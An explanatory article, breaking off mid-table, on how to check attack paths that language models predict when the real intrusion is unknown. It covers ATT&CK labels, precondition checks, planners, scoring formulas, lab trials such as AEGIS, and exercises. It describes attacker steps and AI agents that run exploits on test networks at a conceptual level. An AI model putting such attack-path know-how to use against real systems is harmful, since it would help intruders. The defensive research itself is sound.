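# Validating attack paths predicted by language models when the real attack is not known

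## What a predicted attack path is and why the truth is often unavailable

An attack path is an ordered series of steps that takes an attacker from a starting position to a goal, for example from one stolen password to a network full of encrypted files. Security staff map these paths to find weak points before an intruder does, or to work out afterwards how an intruder got in. They now also use large language models for this. The models readily produce paths, but these are hard to check because the ground truth, a trustworthy record of what the attacker did, is often unavailable. Either no one has attacked the system yet, or the victim has kept the details private.

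An attack tree shows many attack paths in one diagram by splitting the attacker's goal into sub-goals and then into concrete steps. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier introduced the notation in 1999. The attacker must complete every branch under an AND node but only one under an OR node. If the goal requires both a way into the network and control of the backup server, and the tree lists three ways in and two ways to take the server, the tree contains six combinations. A path is one of these combinations with its steps in order, so it is a more specific claim than the tree and can be wrong in more ways.

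### The ATT&CK catalogue

Analysts can describe the same step in different words, so many take their labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces it to exercises on part of MITRE's own corporate network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

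A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given moment, and a technique is one way of achieving it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who wants passwords (the tactic Credential Access) and gets them by copying stored credentials from a computer (a technique). A sub-technique would specify which store the credentials came from. A procedure is the specific way somebody carried out the technique, with a named tool on a named kind of machine. Each technique has a number, such as T1566 for Phishing.

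The current version, ATT&CK 20, appeared on 13 October 2026. For company networks and cloud systems, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 created Stealth and Defense Impairment by splitting an older tactic, Defense Evasion, so studies from before that month use 14 tactics. Anyone comparing a prediction with an older report has to check that both use the same version.

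MITRE treats the tactics in ATT&CK as unordered, although the list looks like a timeline, and a single intrusion need not include all of them. A set of technique names is therefore not yet a path. A single action can also fit more than one label, because a technique can serve several tactics and related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations. For this reason, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) call the labelling of an isolated action inherently ambiguous in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*. ATT&CK also draws mainly on public reports of intrusions, so it has the same gaps as those reports.

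MITRE ATT&CK is now used well beyond the original exercises. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward*, reviewed 417 peer-reviewed papers that use it for purposes from threat modelling to incident response. Roy, Panaousis and colleagues (2023) noted in *SoK* that some industry uses go beyond what MITRE designed it for. Using it to predict an attack that nobody has observed arguably does too.

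### What goes in, what comes out, and for whom

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built largely at Amazon Web Services, that helps designers work out, before a system goes live, how someone could attack it. The tool takes a repository of source code as input. A language model first extracts a description of the application's cloud services, login mechanisms and data flows. A further stage writes threats in a fixed form: an actor with certain access can take a certain action, with certain consequences. The tool then draws one attack tree per threat, and a separate text-matching model attaches ATT&CK techniques to the steps. Across seven sample applications, the output averaged 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. Leo and colleagues do not claim that the trees are formally sound, and they want an expert to review them before anyone relies on them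 in production.

People who defend a running system can give the model more information. In *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026), the system is a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run applications under common management. Another program, not the language model, first finds and ranks the attack paths. The language model receives these paths with the security scanner's findings for each machine. It returns a candidate technique and a confidence for every hop, and an order of priority for the paths.

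Investigators work backward from traces of an attack that has already happened. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) gives models the log data of a scenario and a task, such as finding where the intruder moved from one machine to another. It then compares their answers with labels that researchers had verified. An investigator inside a breached company may have similar logs but no labels, and an outsider usually has neither.

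AI developers, by contrast, worry that their own models will help attackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, recommends writing out the attacker's sequence of steps, with ATT&CK as one aid, and then building scenarios that specify the actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques and the estimated damage. Developers can also draw on observed activity. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses version 18 of ATT&CK to classify 13,873 actions observed across 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models. Only 54 of the accounts used the model for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to the next. The data cover only what people asked Claude to help with, so they would not show an attacker spreading through a network without its help.

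### Three situations without a ground truth

If nobody has attacked a system, no real event can show which predicted attack tree is the true one. This is the case for ThreatForest's sample applications, and Leo and colleagues accept that the truth of a generated step is uncertain. A reviewer can still assess whether an attacker could carry out the steps on the system as its designers describe it.

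Later events may show whether a prediction about a future attack was right, but this check is imperfect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, two of them ransomware against companies, and estimates how often each would occur and succeed. Researchers could later compare these estimates with observed rates. A forecast for a single organisation is harder to check. If the defender reads it and closes the predicted route, the attacker has to take another, and the forecast turns out wrong because the defender acted on it. If no attack comes, the predicted path is never tested.

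If an attack has already happened but its details are unpublished, a prediction about it is already right or wrong. The victim may have logs, and the attackers know what they did, but the person marking the prediction has access to neither. This is common. Strom and colleagues, in a text last revised in 2020, write that the vast majority of discovered incidents are never made public, and the accounts that do appear have gaps. Details can still emerge later, as they did after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a software supplier. Lupinacci and colleagues write that the intruders were inside victims' networks for roughly 14 months before the attack was disclosed in December 2020. During that time, victims had traces of the attack in their logs but lacked the context to recognise them. After the disclosure, analysts compiled a list of more than 70 techniques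 by hand from several companies' reports. A dated prediction is therefore worth keeping, since a record of the attack may turn up later.

### The hospital example

In an invented example, a hospital group confirms a ransomware attack on its systems, in which malicious software encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The group publishes nothing more. An outside analyst gives the announcement to a language model and asks how the attack probably happened. The model returns a path of six steps.

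| Step | What the attacker does | ATT&CK technique | Tactic it serves here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stolen login | Obtains and uses an employee's password | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Initial Access |
| 2. Remote access | Enters through the service that staff use from home | External Remote Services (T1133) | Initial Access |
| 3. Exploration | Looks up which accounts exist | Account Discovery (T1087) | Discovery |
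| 4. Spread | Moves to other machines with remote-login tools | Remote Services (T1021) | Lateral Movement |
| 5. Data theft | Sends files out over the channel that controls the infected machines | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041) | Exfiltration |
| 6. Encryption | Locks the hospital's files | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) | Impact |

The model also returns a list of 20 techniques that it predicts an investigation will find. The list contains the six above and fourteen others, including Phishing (T1566), OS Credential Dumping (T1003) and Archive Collected Data (T1560). It is a less specific prediction than the path because it has no order and can include alternative ways the attacker could have first gained access.

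The announcement supports only the last of the six steps, and the analyst had included that step in the question, so it should not count as a correct prediction.

### Four claims that a path can make

Somebody who calls the hospital path "valid" could mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that the path is well formed, meaning that the technique names exist, the ID numbers match them, and the steps are in an order that a reader or a program can follow. Checking this requires only the path's text and a copy of ATT&CK. The hospital path passes, but it would also pass as a prediction about a bank. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) shows how much more a workable plan requires. It uses a planning program to search for a chain of actions, and counts a technique as solved only if the program finds a plan and a manual check confirms that the chain is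 coherent, "not merely syntactically valid".

A path is feasible if an attacker could carry out all its steps, in order, on the system in question. Checking this requires either facts about the system, such as whether the remote-access service requires a second proof of identity or whether an office computer can reach the file server, or a trial on the real network or a realistic one, like the exercise network in *AEGIS* (2026). A catalogue cannot settle it. One broken step makes the whole path infeasible, and the scoring in *GARAGE* (2026) reflects this. A judging model marks each step as valid (1), partial (0.5) or broken (0), and every step after the first broken one also gets 0. The sum is divided by the number of steps and multiplied by 60 to give the completeness score. Suppose the hospital's remote-access service requires a second proof of identity, which the attacker lacks. Step 2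 is then broken, and the path scores 10 out of 60, whereas it would score 50 if each step counted separately. *GARAGE* scores knowledge of techniques separately from feasibility because a model can be strong on the first and weak on the second, which is common among models whose weights anyone can download.

To call a path likely is to say something about attackers, and the evidence has to be about attackers too: how often they do this, compared with the other things that they could do. Huff, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it from recorded sequences of techniques, with a statistical model and not a language model. The chance that technique *a* comes next after a recent history *c* is

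p(a | c) = (C(c, a) + α) / (C(c) + α|V|)

where C(c, a) is the weighted count of times that *a* followed *c*, C(c) is the count for *c* itself, |V| is the number of possible techniques, and α is a small constant that keeps unseen techniques from getting a probability of zero. With invented numbers: if the history occurred 8 times, the technique followed 5 times, α is 0.1 and there are 200 techniques, the estimate is 5.1/28, or about 18 percent, although the raw share is 63 percent. When records are few, the constant has a great deal of influence. Records of complete attacks are in fact few, as Huff and colleagues acknowledge, and their model falls back on shorter histories when a long one has too little data behind it.

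Two other quantities are easy to mistake for likelihood. One is the chance that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues assume that every step must succeed for the attack to succeed, so if each of six steps has a 90 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the attack succeeds about 53 percent of the time. Their model has separate terms for how many attackers try it and how often. The other quantity is a score called "confidence". In the Kubernetes tool, a hop's confidence comes from the severity of the worst scanner finding at its starting point, and the path's score is the geometric mean of its hops' scores. Hops of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62. If those were the probabilities of each hop succeeding after the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all three would be 0.24. The score ranks weaknesses and should not be read as the odds that anyone will exploit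 them.

For the hospital, the evidence on likelihood is decent but generic. Data Encrypted for Impact and Exfiltration Over C2 Channel are among the five most frequently mapped techniques in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), a collection built from threat reports. That is a reason to expect them in many intrusions, but it applies equally to victims in other industries.

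The strongest claim about a predicted path is that the attacker followed it. Supporting it requires traces from the hospital's own systems, or an account by somebody who has examined them. Lupinacci and colleagues call system records first-hand evidence and reports second-hand. Even first-hand evidence has to be interpreted. In their 347 staged tests on Linux machines, the best local model placed the right technique among its top five guesses about 67 percent of the time. A frontier cloud model, which they used as an upper reference, did 24 to 28 percentage points better than local ones.

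If the attacker took the path, it was feasible, at least on that day. It need not have been likely, since attackers sometimes do unusual things. However, a feasible or likely path is not necessarily the one the attacker took. The hospital's intruder may have bought the password, tricked an employee into giving it away, or broken in through an unpatched server. Each of these paths can be well formed, feasible and reasonably common, and each can end in encrypted files, so the hospital's announcement is consistent with all of them.

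## Automated checks of names, components and order of steps

A program can check a predicted path in four ways without knowing the real attack. It can look up the technique numbers, and it can confirm that the named machines exist, that each technique applies to the machine's operating system, and that earlier steps supply what later steps need. The last three checks require facts about the hospital, which an outside analyst may not have. An error planted in the hospital path shows what each check can catch.

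### Numbers, machines and platforms

Suppose the model adds a step where the intruder switches off the antivirus software and labels it T1562.001. In MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, that number stood for disabling security tools, under *Impair Defenses*, until version 19 came out in April 2026. MITRE then merged the entry into a new technique, T1685, according to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* from Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software. A checker using version 20 therefore rejects a label that a checker still using version 18 accepts.

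This is a mild error because the step describes something that intruders really do. A good checker can distinguish it from an invented number. MITRE calls an entry "revoked" if another entry has replaced it and "deprecated" if it was retired without a replacement. The checker can therefore suggest T1685 here, but it can't suggest a replacement for a number that never existed.

The checker should compare names as well as numbers. MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which kept the number TA0005, and Defense Impairment, which got a new number. If the model files the antivirus step under TA0005, a check of the number alone will accept it, even though TA0005 now covers hiding from defences rather than disabling them.

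For the second check, suppose the model predicts that the intruder spreads to a server called BACKUP-02, but the hospital has no such server. A program with a list of the hospital's machines finds this error at once. ThreatForest, by Leo and colleagues, uses a similar rule-based test to reject threats that refer to components missing from the system description. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models also invent names when recommending "skills", add-ons for AI agents, and that most of these names were plausible. The median rate of invention was 38.8 percent for questions from Hacker News and Reddit and 50.1 percent for questions from Stack Exchange.

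A low rate of invented names can also be misleading. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini had a rate of only 6.5 percent, mainly because it recommended nothing for 52.5 percent of the prompts. Similarly, an attack path that mentions only "a server" can pass because the program has no name to look up. It therefore helps to count how many components a path names as well as how many of them exist.

The third planted error is a password theft on a Windows office computer, labelled T1003.008. The number is valid and the computer exists, but the technique copies two password files found on Linux machines. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) lists Linux as the technique's only platform, so a program that compares the listed platforms with the computer's operating system rejects the step.

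Many entries are too broad for this check to catch much. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), the entry for T1685, lists seven platforms. One of them is ESXi, which runs many virtual servers on one physical machine and was not listed under the entry's old number. The same step on an ESXi machine could therefore fail against the old catalogue and pass against the new one.

Even on a Linux machine, the password theft might fail, because by default only the administrator account can read one of the two files, and the platform list does not show whether the intruder has that account.

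### Whether each step has what it needs

To check that, the program needs to know what must be true before each step and what becomes true after it. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence*, write each step as a set of preconditions, an action and a set of postconditions. A precondition p of step j is unsupported if

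p ∉ F₀ and p ∉ Post₁ ∪ … ∪ Postⱼ₋₁

where F₀ is the set of facts that hold at the start and Postₖ is the set of facts that step k produces. In words, nobody assumed p at the start and no earlier step brought it about.

The hospital path could be written out like this:

| Step | What must already be true | What becomes true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stolen login | An employee's password can be obtained (starting fact) | The intruder has a working login |
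| 2. Remote access | The intruder has a working login; the remote-access service accepts a password alone (starting fact) | The intruder has a session on an office computer |
| 3. Exploration | The intruder has a session on an office computer | The intruder knows the account names |
| 4. Spread | The intruder has that session and knows the account names; the stolen account may log in to the file server (starting fact) | The intruder has a session on the file server |
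| 5. Data theft | The intruder has a session on the file server; a control channel runs from the file server to the intruder | The intruder has copies of the files |
| 6. Encryption | The intruder has a session on the file server | The files are locked |

The planted error here moves step 4 ahead of step 2. Every number, machine and platform is still correct, but the intruder now spreads from an office computer he has not yet reached, so the program reports the missing session.

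The check also finds a fault that nobody planted. Step 5 sends files out over a control channel, but no step sets one up. The analyst can either add a step in which the intruder installs a remote-control program or add the channel to the starting facts. Either change makes the path pass, even though no evidence from the hospital supports it.

Some of the gaps that a program reports are faults in the write-up. If one step produces "internal access" and the next requires "a session on an office computer", the program treats these as different facts. Hou and colleagues deal with this by translating all conditions into a fixed vocabulary. Their system uses language models to extract steps and conditions from incident reports, repairs broken links, and turns the result into logical rules. On 20 reports with 334 steps that people had validated, the rules led to the attacker's goal in 19 cases.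 The rules came from these same reports after repair, and the attacks had already happened, so the result mostly shows that the extracted steps connect and is weak evidence that they would work on another network.

Rules of this kind also add facts but never remove them. If the intruder guesses passwords until the hospital's system locks the stolen account, "The intruder has a working login" stays on the list, and later steps that depend on it still pass.

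### What a planning program adds

Planning programs can handle that case, because an action's effects can make a fact false as well as true. The program begins with the starting facts, looks for actions whose preconditions hold, applies their effects, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or runs out of options. PDDL, which dates from 1998, is a common notation for the actions, and *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to generate attack paths in it. If the program searches freely, it may reach the goal by a route other than the predicted one, so to test a particular path, the analyst has to make it apply that path's steps in order.

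*Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* shows how much a planner's output depends on the facts it receives. Atomic Red Team is a public library of small tests that each carry out one ATT&CK technique. The researcher ran tests for 16 techniques on an isolated Windows machine. A language model then translated the test descriptions and results into preconditions and effects, and a planner called Fast Downward alone determined the order of the steps. The model's translations needed 89 corrections across 808 conditions, or about 11 percent.

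The planner found plans for 13 of the 16 techniques. It correctly found none for the other three, because no test of them had succeeded and so the researcher had given the planner no actions for them. Four of the 13 form a chain: run commands in PowerShell, set a program to start at login, copy passwords from memory, and spread to another machine through Windows file sharing.

This chain is a valid plan, but two of its links are weak. All 11 tests of the password-copying step had failed, and the step is in the plan only because the researcher gave it a placeholder precondition. The second step depends on the first only because the researcher added that link to set the order, although the second step worked without it in tests. The chain matches a reference chain exactly, but the researcher built the reference by reasoning about the usual order of tactics and chose the four techniques to fit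 the same attack scenario. The study does not compare the chain with a real incident.

The study's most useful result for the hospital comes from the last step in the chain, a form of step 4 in the hospital path. An account with administrator rights on the target machine could not run the command over the network. The researcher then changed one Windows setting, which by default limits what such accounts can do when they log in remotely, and the same command worked from the same account. A planner that checks only whether the intruder "has administrator rights" would therefore approve a step that fails on any machine with the default setting. The mistake is in the planner's description of Windows, so more planning would not expose it. *AEGIS* avoids the problem by running each exploit on the target machine instead of writing out its preconditions.

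### Scores for a whole tree

Some researchers combine several checks into one score. Marín-Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models*, asked two models to draw attack trees for an imagined defence ministry's supply system, which runs on Amazon's cloud. They scored each tree on three measures, where n is the number of attack steps in the tree:

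Known techniques = 100 × ΣMᵢ / n

Ordered steps = 100 × (1 − (N_d + N_sc) / n)

Usable steps = 100 × Σ(Cᵢ + Iᵢ + Rᵢ) / 3n

Mᵢ is 1 if step i matches an ATT&CK technique appropriate to the attack, and 0 otherwise. N_d counts steps that depart from the order in a source document given to the model, and N_sc counts steps that lead to no other step although they are not the end of the attack. Cᵢ is 1 if the step has a real and appropriate command, Iᵢ is 1 if it has the inputs the command needs, and Rᵢ is 1 if it describes the expected result. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

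| Measure | QwQ-32B | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known techniques | 22.22 (4 of 18 steps) | 11.11 (1 of 9 steps) |
| Ordered steps | 100 | 100 |
| Usable steps | 92.59 (50 of 54 points) | 74.07 (20 of 27 points) |
| Overall | 71.60 | 61.73 |

QwQ-32B's average score is above 70 even though only 4 of its 18 steps match an appropriate technique. Marín-Caballero and colleagues describe its use of ATT&CK as reliable, "with minimal hallucination", which is hard to reconcile with so few matches. The trees from QwQ-32B and GPT-4 both get full marks for order, although they note some ambiguous links in GPT-4's tree.

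A program can compute only part of this. It can count dead ends, look up technique numbers and see whether a step includes something that looks like a command. Deciding whether a technique or command is appropriate to the attack takes judgement, and the formulas give no rule for it. The order measure needs a source document to compare with. No account of the hospital attack exists, so the analyst would have to use a general guide to ransomware, and the score would then measure how closely the model had followed that guide. In addition to computing the scores, Marín-Caballero and colleagues have a security analyst look for irrelevant attacks, invented defences and disconnected steps.

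A false path can score 100 even with a careful human judge. If the judge accepts all six labels in the original hospital path and finds no fault with the order, the path gets 100 for known techniques and 100 for order. It gets 0 for usability because it contains no commands, inputs or expected results, so the average is about 67. If the analyst then asks the model to fill in those details and the judge finds them appropriate, the score rises to 100. It would be 100 even if the intruder had actually come in through an unpatched server, because none of the terms depends on what happened at the hospital.

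### Valid names and correct techniques

Researchers need cases with a published answer to see how far valid names can be from correct ones. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct attacks from 11 reports by the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The reports, published between 2020 and 2024, describe real intrusions and average about 41 pages. Adversary emulation means imitating a known attacker on a test network to check whether the defences detect the imitated attack.

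The model first read a report and listed the attacker's aims. It then received a description of the test network and turned each aim into commands, each with a technique number. Caldera, a free tool from MITRE, ran the commands on up to three Windows machines, and the model had up to three chances to repair those that failed. Choi and colleagues tested four models, with five runs per report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reports best overall, with an average of 27.3 steps per attack:

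| Measure | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Generated steps whose technique number exists in ATT&CK | 94.91% |
| Generated techniques that also appear in the report (precision) | 73.95% |
| Techniques in the report that the model reproduced (recall) | 52.48% |

Nearly all the numbers were valid, but about a quarter of the techniques the model listed were not in the report, and it missed almost half of those that were. The first figure counts every step and the second counts each technique once, so the difference between them is not an exact error rate. The gap is clearer in individual reports. For one on a ransomware operation called Gwisin, every number was valid, but precision was about 60 percent and recall about 37 percent.

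The validity figure also depends on which version of the catalogue is used. Choi and colleagues used version 15.1, which was current only from April to October 2024, according to MITRE's *Version History*. The retired antivirus number from the hospital example would have counted as valid under that version.

Some mismatches are not serious mistakes. In one run on a report about targeted phishing, 19 techniques appeared in both the report and the model's attack, 2 only in the model's attack and 35 only in the report. Precision was therefore 19/21, or about 90 percent, and recall was 19/54, or about 35 percent. The model's attack included some of the 35 in substance. For example, one of its steps created and started a Windows service, which the report listed as two techniques. Others, such as planting a web shell (a hidden page through which an intruder can send commands to a server), were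 missing.

Scores also depend on the answer key. When Choi and colleagues ran the same system on ten different reports that an earlier study had used, precision fell to 27 percent and recall to 35 percent. One of those reports named only five techniques, so almost anything the model added counted as an error.

In the main test, about 70 percent of the steps ran successfully at first and 84 percent after repairs, and all 11 attacks reached their final goal. Of the 476 failed commands, 117 lacked something that a precondition check looks for, such as the right permissions or the success of an earlier step. These results may overstate success, because the instructions allowed the model to substitute a command that only prints text where a real one was impossible.

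The model had the report in all of this, so its task was closer to transcription than to prediction. A model given only the hospital's announcement has much less information, but its technique numbers could still all be valid, since even 20 numbers drawn at random from the current catalogue would score 100 percent on that measure.

Once the analyst has corrected the planted errors and added a step that sets up the control channel, the hospital path passes all four checks. This means it is well formed and feasible within the analyst's model of the hospital. In that model, the analyst guessed that the remote-access service accepts a password alone and that the stolen account is allowed to log in to the file server. If either guess is wrong about the real network, the path fails at the step that depends on it.

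## Testing a path in a laboratory network or an exercise

Someone who works at the hospital could build an isolated copy of the network, using the real settings in place of the analyst's two guesses, and test the attack path on it. An outside analyst would have to build the copy from the guesses, so a successful test would show only that the path works if the guesses are right.

### How a trial works

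The testers build the copy, usually from virtual machines, and cut it off from the internet. They fix the attacker's starting position and decide in advance what will count as success at each step. On the hospital copy, step 4 could count as successful if the tester creates a file with an agreed name on the file server, and step 5 if a dummy patient record arrives on a collecting machine outside the network. The testers then run the steps in order. They record each command, its time, its output and the account it ran under, and they keep the logs from the target machines. They restore every machine before the next run, because changes left by one run could help the next.

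Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, set up two trials of this kind, in which attacking agents tried to spread from one machine to another. Each trial was an ordered chain of tasks with an explicit condition for success, and a language model judged whether the agents had met it.

The result of a test depends heavily on what counts as success. All 11 attacks that Choi and colleagues reconstructed from Korean incident reports reached their final goal, but a goal counted as reached if a step with the right tactic and technique had run successfully. The Caldera platform returns a command's output, error messages and exit code (a number that indicates whether the command finished without an error). A command can finish without an error and still achieve nothing for the attacker.

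*AEGIS* has a stricter condition. The Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre built this system to generate attack paths for defence exercises. Experts had previously needed up to 30 person-months to write two paths for a three-day scenario. AEGIS starts with full access to the network and scans every machine. Language models then search for published exploits, which are ready-made ways of using a known weakness. An agent tries each exploit separately from an attacking machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a firewall elsewhere can't make a working exploit appear to fail. If the exploit appears to have worked, the agent writes a file to a set location on the target. AEGIS then checks for the file through its own administrator connection instead of relying on the agent's report.

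Exploits that pass can still fail as a chain, so AEGIS next runs them in sequence from a machine outside the network. Each attempt takes 10 to 20 minutes, which makes it impractical to try every combination. To decide what to try first, AEGIS gives each possible step *a* from position *s* a starting value:

Q(s, a) = p × 0.9 × V(s′)

Here p is the confidence that the step will work, s′ is the position it leads to, and V(s′) is the value of the best step from there. The factor of 0.9 penalises long routes. In an invented example where reaching the goal has a value of 1, two steps at a confidence of 0.8 each score about 0.52, and four steps at 0.9 each score about 0.43. AEGIS would try the two-step route first, although the four-step route is slightly more likely to work (66 percent against 64). This is sensible when attempts are slow, but it biases AEGIS towards short paths regardless of what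 attackers prefer.

Before building AEGIS, the Singapore team tried two existing tools on the same network. Each ran three times, for between 2 and 5.5 hours a run, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no inside access. Both found machines and possible weaknesses, but neither spread from one machine to another. One dismissed an exploit that might have worked, without trying it, because the version number didn't match. The comparison with AEGIS doesn't isolate the effect of inside access, since AEGIS also used a different model and design. It does suggest that an outsider may be able to carry out every step of a path that he would never have found.

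### What success and failure show

A successful trial shows that one sequence of steps worked on one copy of a network, with that copy's settings. Those settings can make the attack easier. Choi and colleagues switched off Windows Defender and other security products so that they could judge the generated attacks alone, and they set up services that particular attacks needed, such as a web server. Their commands reached the first machine through a Caldera program already running there. The three machines passed an average of 91 percent of an official Korean security checklist, and Choi and colleagues considered the network adequately secured. However, the failed items included recent security patches on all three machines, the firewall on two and antivirus software on the third. A high pass rate means little here if the failed items might have stopped the attack.

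Marín-Caballero and colleagues successfully carried out one branch of the attack tree that QwQ-32B had drawn for their imagined defence ministry. The attacker obtained temporary credentials in Amazon's cloud and used them to take actions it had not previously been allowed to take. Few of the tree's steps had matched an appropriate ATT&CK technique, so a poorly labelled path can still work. But the experiment gave the attacker a set of misconfigured permissions to start with, so it doesn't show whether a real ministry would have made that mistake.

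Steps that depend on people are even harder to test. When an AEGIS path needs an employee to open an email attachment, a human operator opens it in the employee's place. On the hospital copy, the testers would hand over the password for step 1, so the trial would assume the theft and test only what happens after it.

Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent can fail for reasons that do not make the path infeasible. In the trials by Mamun and colleagues, the agents failed often, largely because of badly formed commands, an unstable test environment, and repeated mistakes in handling credentials and tracking the state of the attack. In *AEGIS*, too, one exploit may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Repetition helps, but a path that works in 53 percent of runs still has roughly a 10 percent chance of failing three independent runs in a row.

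The hospital could also compare the trial's logs with its own to see whether the real intruder left the same traces. However, *AttackMate* (2026) reports that, in earlier evaluations, attacks run with Caldera and Atomic Red Team generated different log events than the same attacks done by hand. A mismatch may therefore come from the testing tool, even if the intruder took the predicted path.

### A plan moved to another operating system

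If the path works on a copy of the hospital's network made only of Windows machines, the hospital still doesn't know whether it would work on its Linux servers. Testers can ask a language model to translate the plan for Linux, but the translated plan may not work even if all its labels are right.

Elmisery (2026), in *Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures*, examined such a case: a 29-step plan that imitates the ransomware operation BlackCat, also called ALPHV, and that a model had translated from Windows to Linux. He represented each version as a graph, with steps as points and dependencies as arrows, and counted the smallest number of edits that would turn one graph into the other. The similarity score is

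similarity = 1 − edits / 29

and it depends on what has to match for two steps to count as the same.

| What has to match | Edits | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATT&CK technique | 0 | 1.000 |
| ATT&CK tactic | 0 | 1.000 |
| Kind of trace that the step leaves | 3 | 0.897 |
| Kind of log that a detection rule would read | 0 | 1.000 |

The translation is nearly perfect by these measures, but it scored 0.43 for technical realism. The best overall score was 0.674. Elmisery required 0.80 before anyone deployed the plan, which would have taken a realism score of 0.990. A model can rename the tools in a plan but keep the logic of the old operating system, and comparing technique labels won't detect that.

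The perfect technique score comes from comparing steps that hold the same place in the procedure, but a supplementary analysis without that alignment found that some techniques had changed. For example, a step for entering through remote desktop had become one for sending data out unencrypted. All of these structural scores compare written plans, so they don't measure how many of the 29 steps would run on a Linux machine.

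### Believable scenarios at CIDeX 2025

The Singapore team also tested *AEGIS* outside the laboratory, at the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) in 2025. The office-network part of the exercise had 46 machines: 30 Windows workstations, 11 servers and 5 network appliances. Six teams of defenders each faced three attack scenarios over three days. Human experts had written two, which all the teams received. AEGIS generated the third, with one version for three teams and a different version for the other three.

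The day after the exercise, participants rated each scenario on a seven-point scale without knowing which one AEGIS had generated. The questionnaire's 12 items covered how much they felt they had learned, how engaged they were, and how challenging and believable the scenario was. For believability, participants judged whether the adversary's strategy had felt real, whether each action followed logically from earlier ones, and whether the attack was a credible threat to the organisation in the scenario. Of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario, 84 answered and 75 gave usable responses.

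Average believability was 5.66 for the AEGIS scenarios and 5.69 for the human-written ones. The study could have been too small to detect a larger difference, so the team tested for equivalence directly. They treated a gap of less than half a standard deviation, about half a point on this scale, as too small to matter. The estimated gap was 0.03 standard deviations in favour of the human scenarios, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.26 in their favour to 0.20 in favour of AEGIS. The whole interval lies inside the limits, as do the intervals for the other three qualities.

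This is good evidence that AEGIS can supply scenarios for training, which is what the team set out to show. Nobody compared its paths with a real intrusion, so the results do not show whether AEGIS predicts what attackers do. The team says that, for training, paths "need not be operationally indistinguishable from real" ones.

Defenders rated the scenarios about equally believable despite large differences between them. Attackers compromised 3 and 4 machines in the two AEGIS scenarios, but 11 and 28 in the human-written ones, because there they gained control of the whole Windows domain and then spread to many machines at once. The human-written scenarios also included two to four ways of keeping access for later, while the AEGIS scenarios included none. The defenders had seen the traces the attacks left behind, not the full list of techniques. The four ratings were also strongly correlated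 (0.83 to 0.90), so a participant's believability score largely reflected how good the scenario seemed overall.

The exercise itself had further limits. Participants gave their ratings from memory, more than a third of those invited didn't respond, and four scenarios at one event are too few to support general claims about generated paths.

### The MulVAL test

Besides collecting opinions, the organisers of an exercise can record what the attackers did. This record can serve as the missing ground truth. Somebody makes a prediction about the network, the attackers carry out their attack without seeing the prediction, and the record then shows whether it was correct.

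Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with observed attacks. MulVAL uses fixed rules rather than a language model. From a description of a network, it works out which machines an attacker could take over and through which chains of weaknesses, and produces a diagram called an attack graph. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had made this comparison for such a tool before.

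The networks belonged to eight fictitious organisations and had 199 machines, running various versions of Windows and Linux and ordinary office software. Scripts simulated the employees, using patterns from the computer use of 17 real people, except that the scripts opened every attachment and clicked every link they received. The files used to create the networks gave MulVAL their layout and user accounts, and Nexpose, a commercial scanner, provided a list of each machine's known vulnerabilities. From this information, MulVAL produced 495,360 attack paths.

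Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish Armed Forces, then attacked for 48 hours in November 2012. Their task was to find secret keys hidden in the networks, and they limited themselves to publicly available tools and publicly known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and took full control of 40 machines.

| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not succeed | Share that fell |
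| --- | --- | --- | --- |
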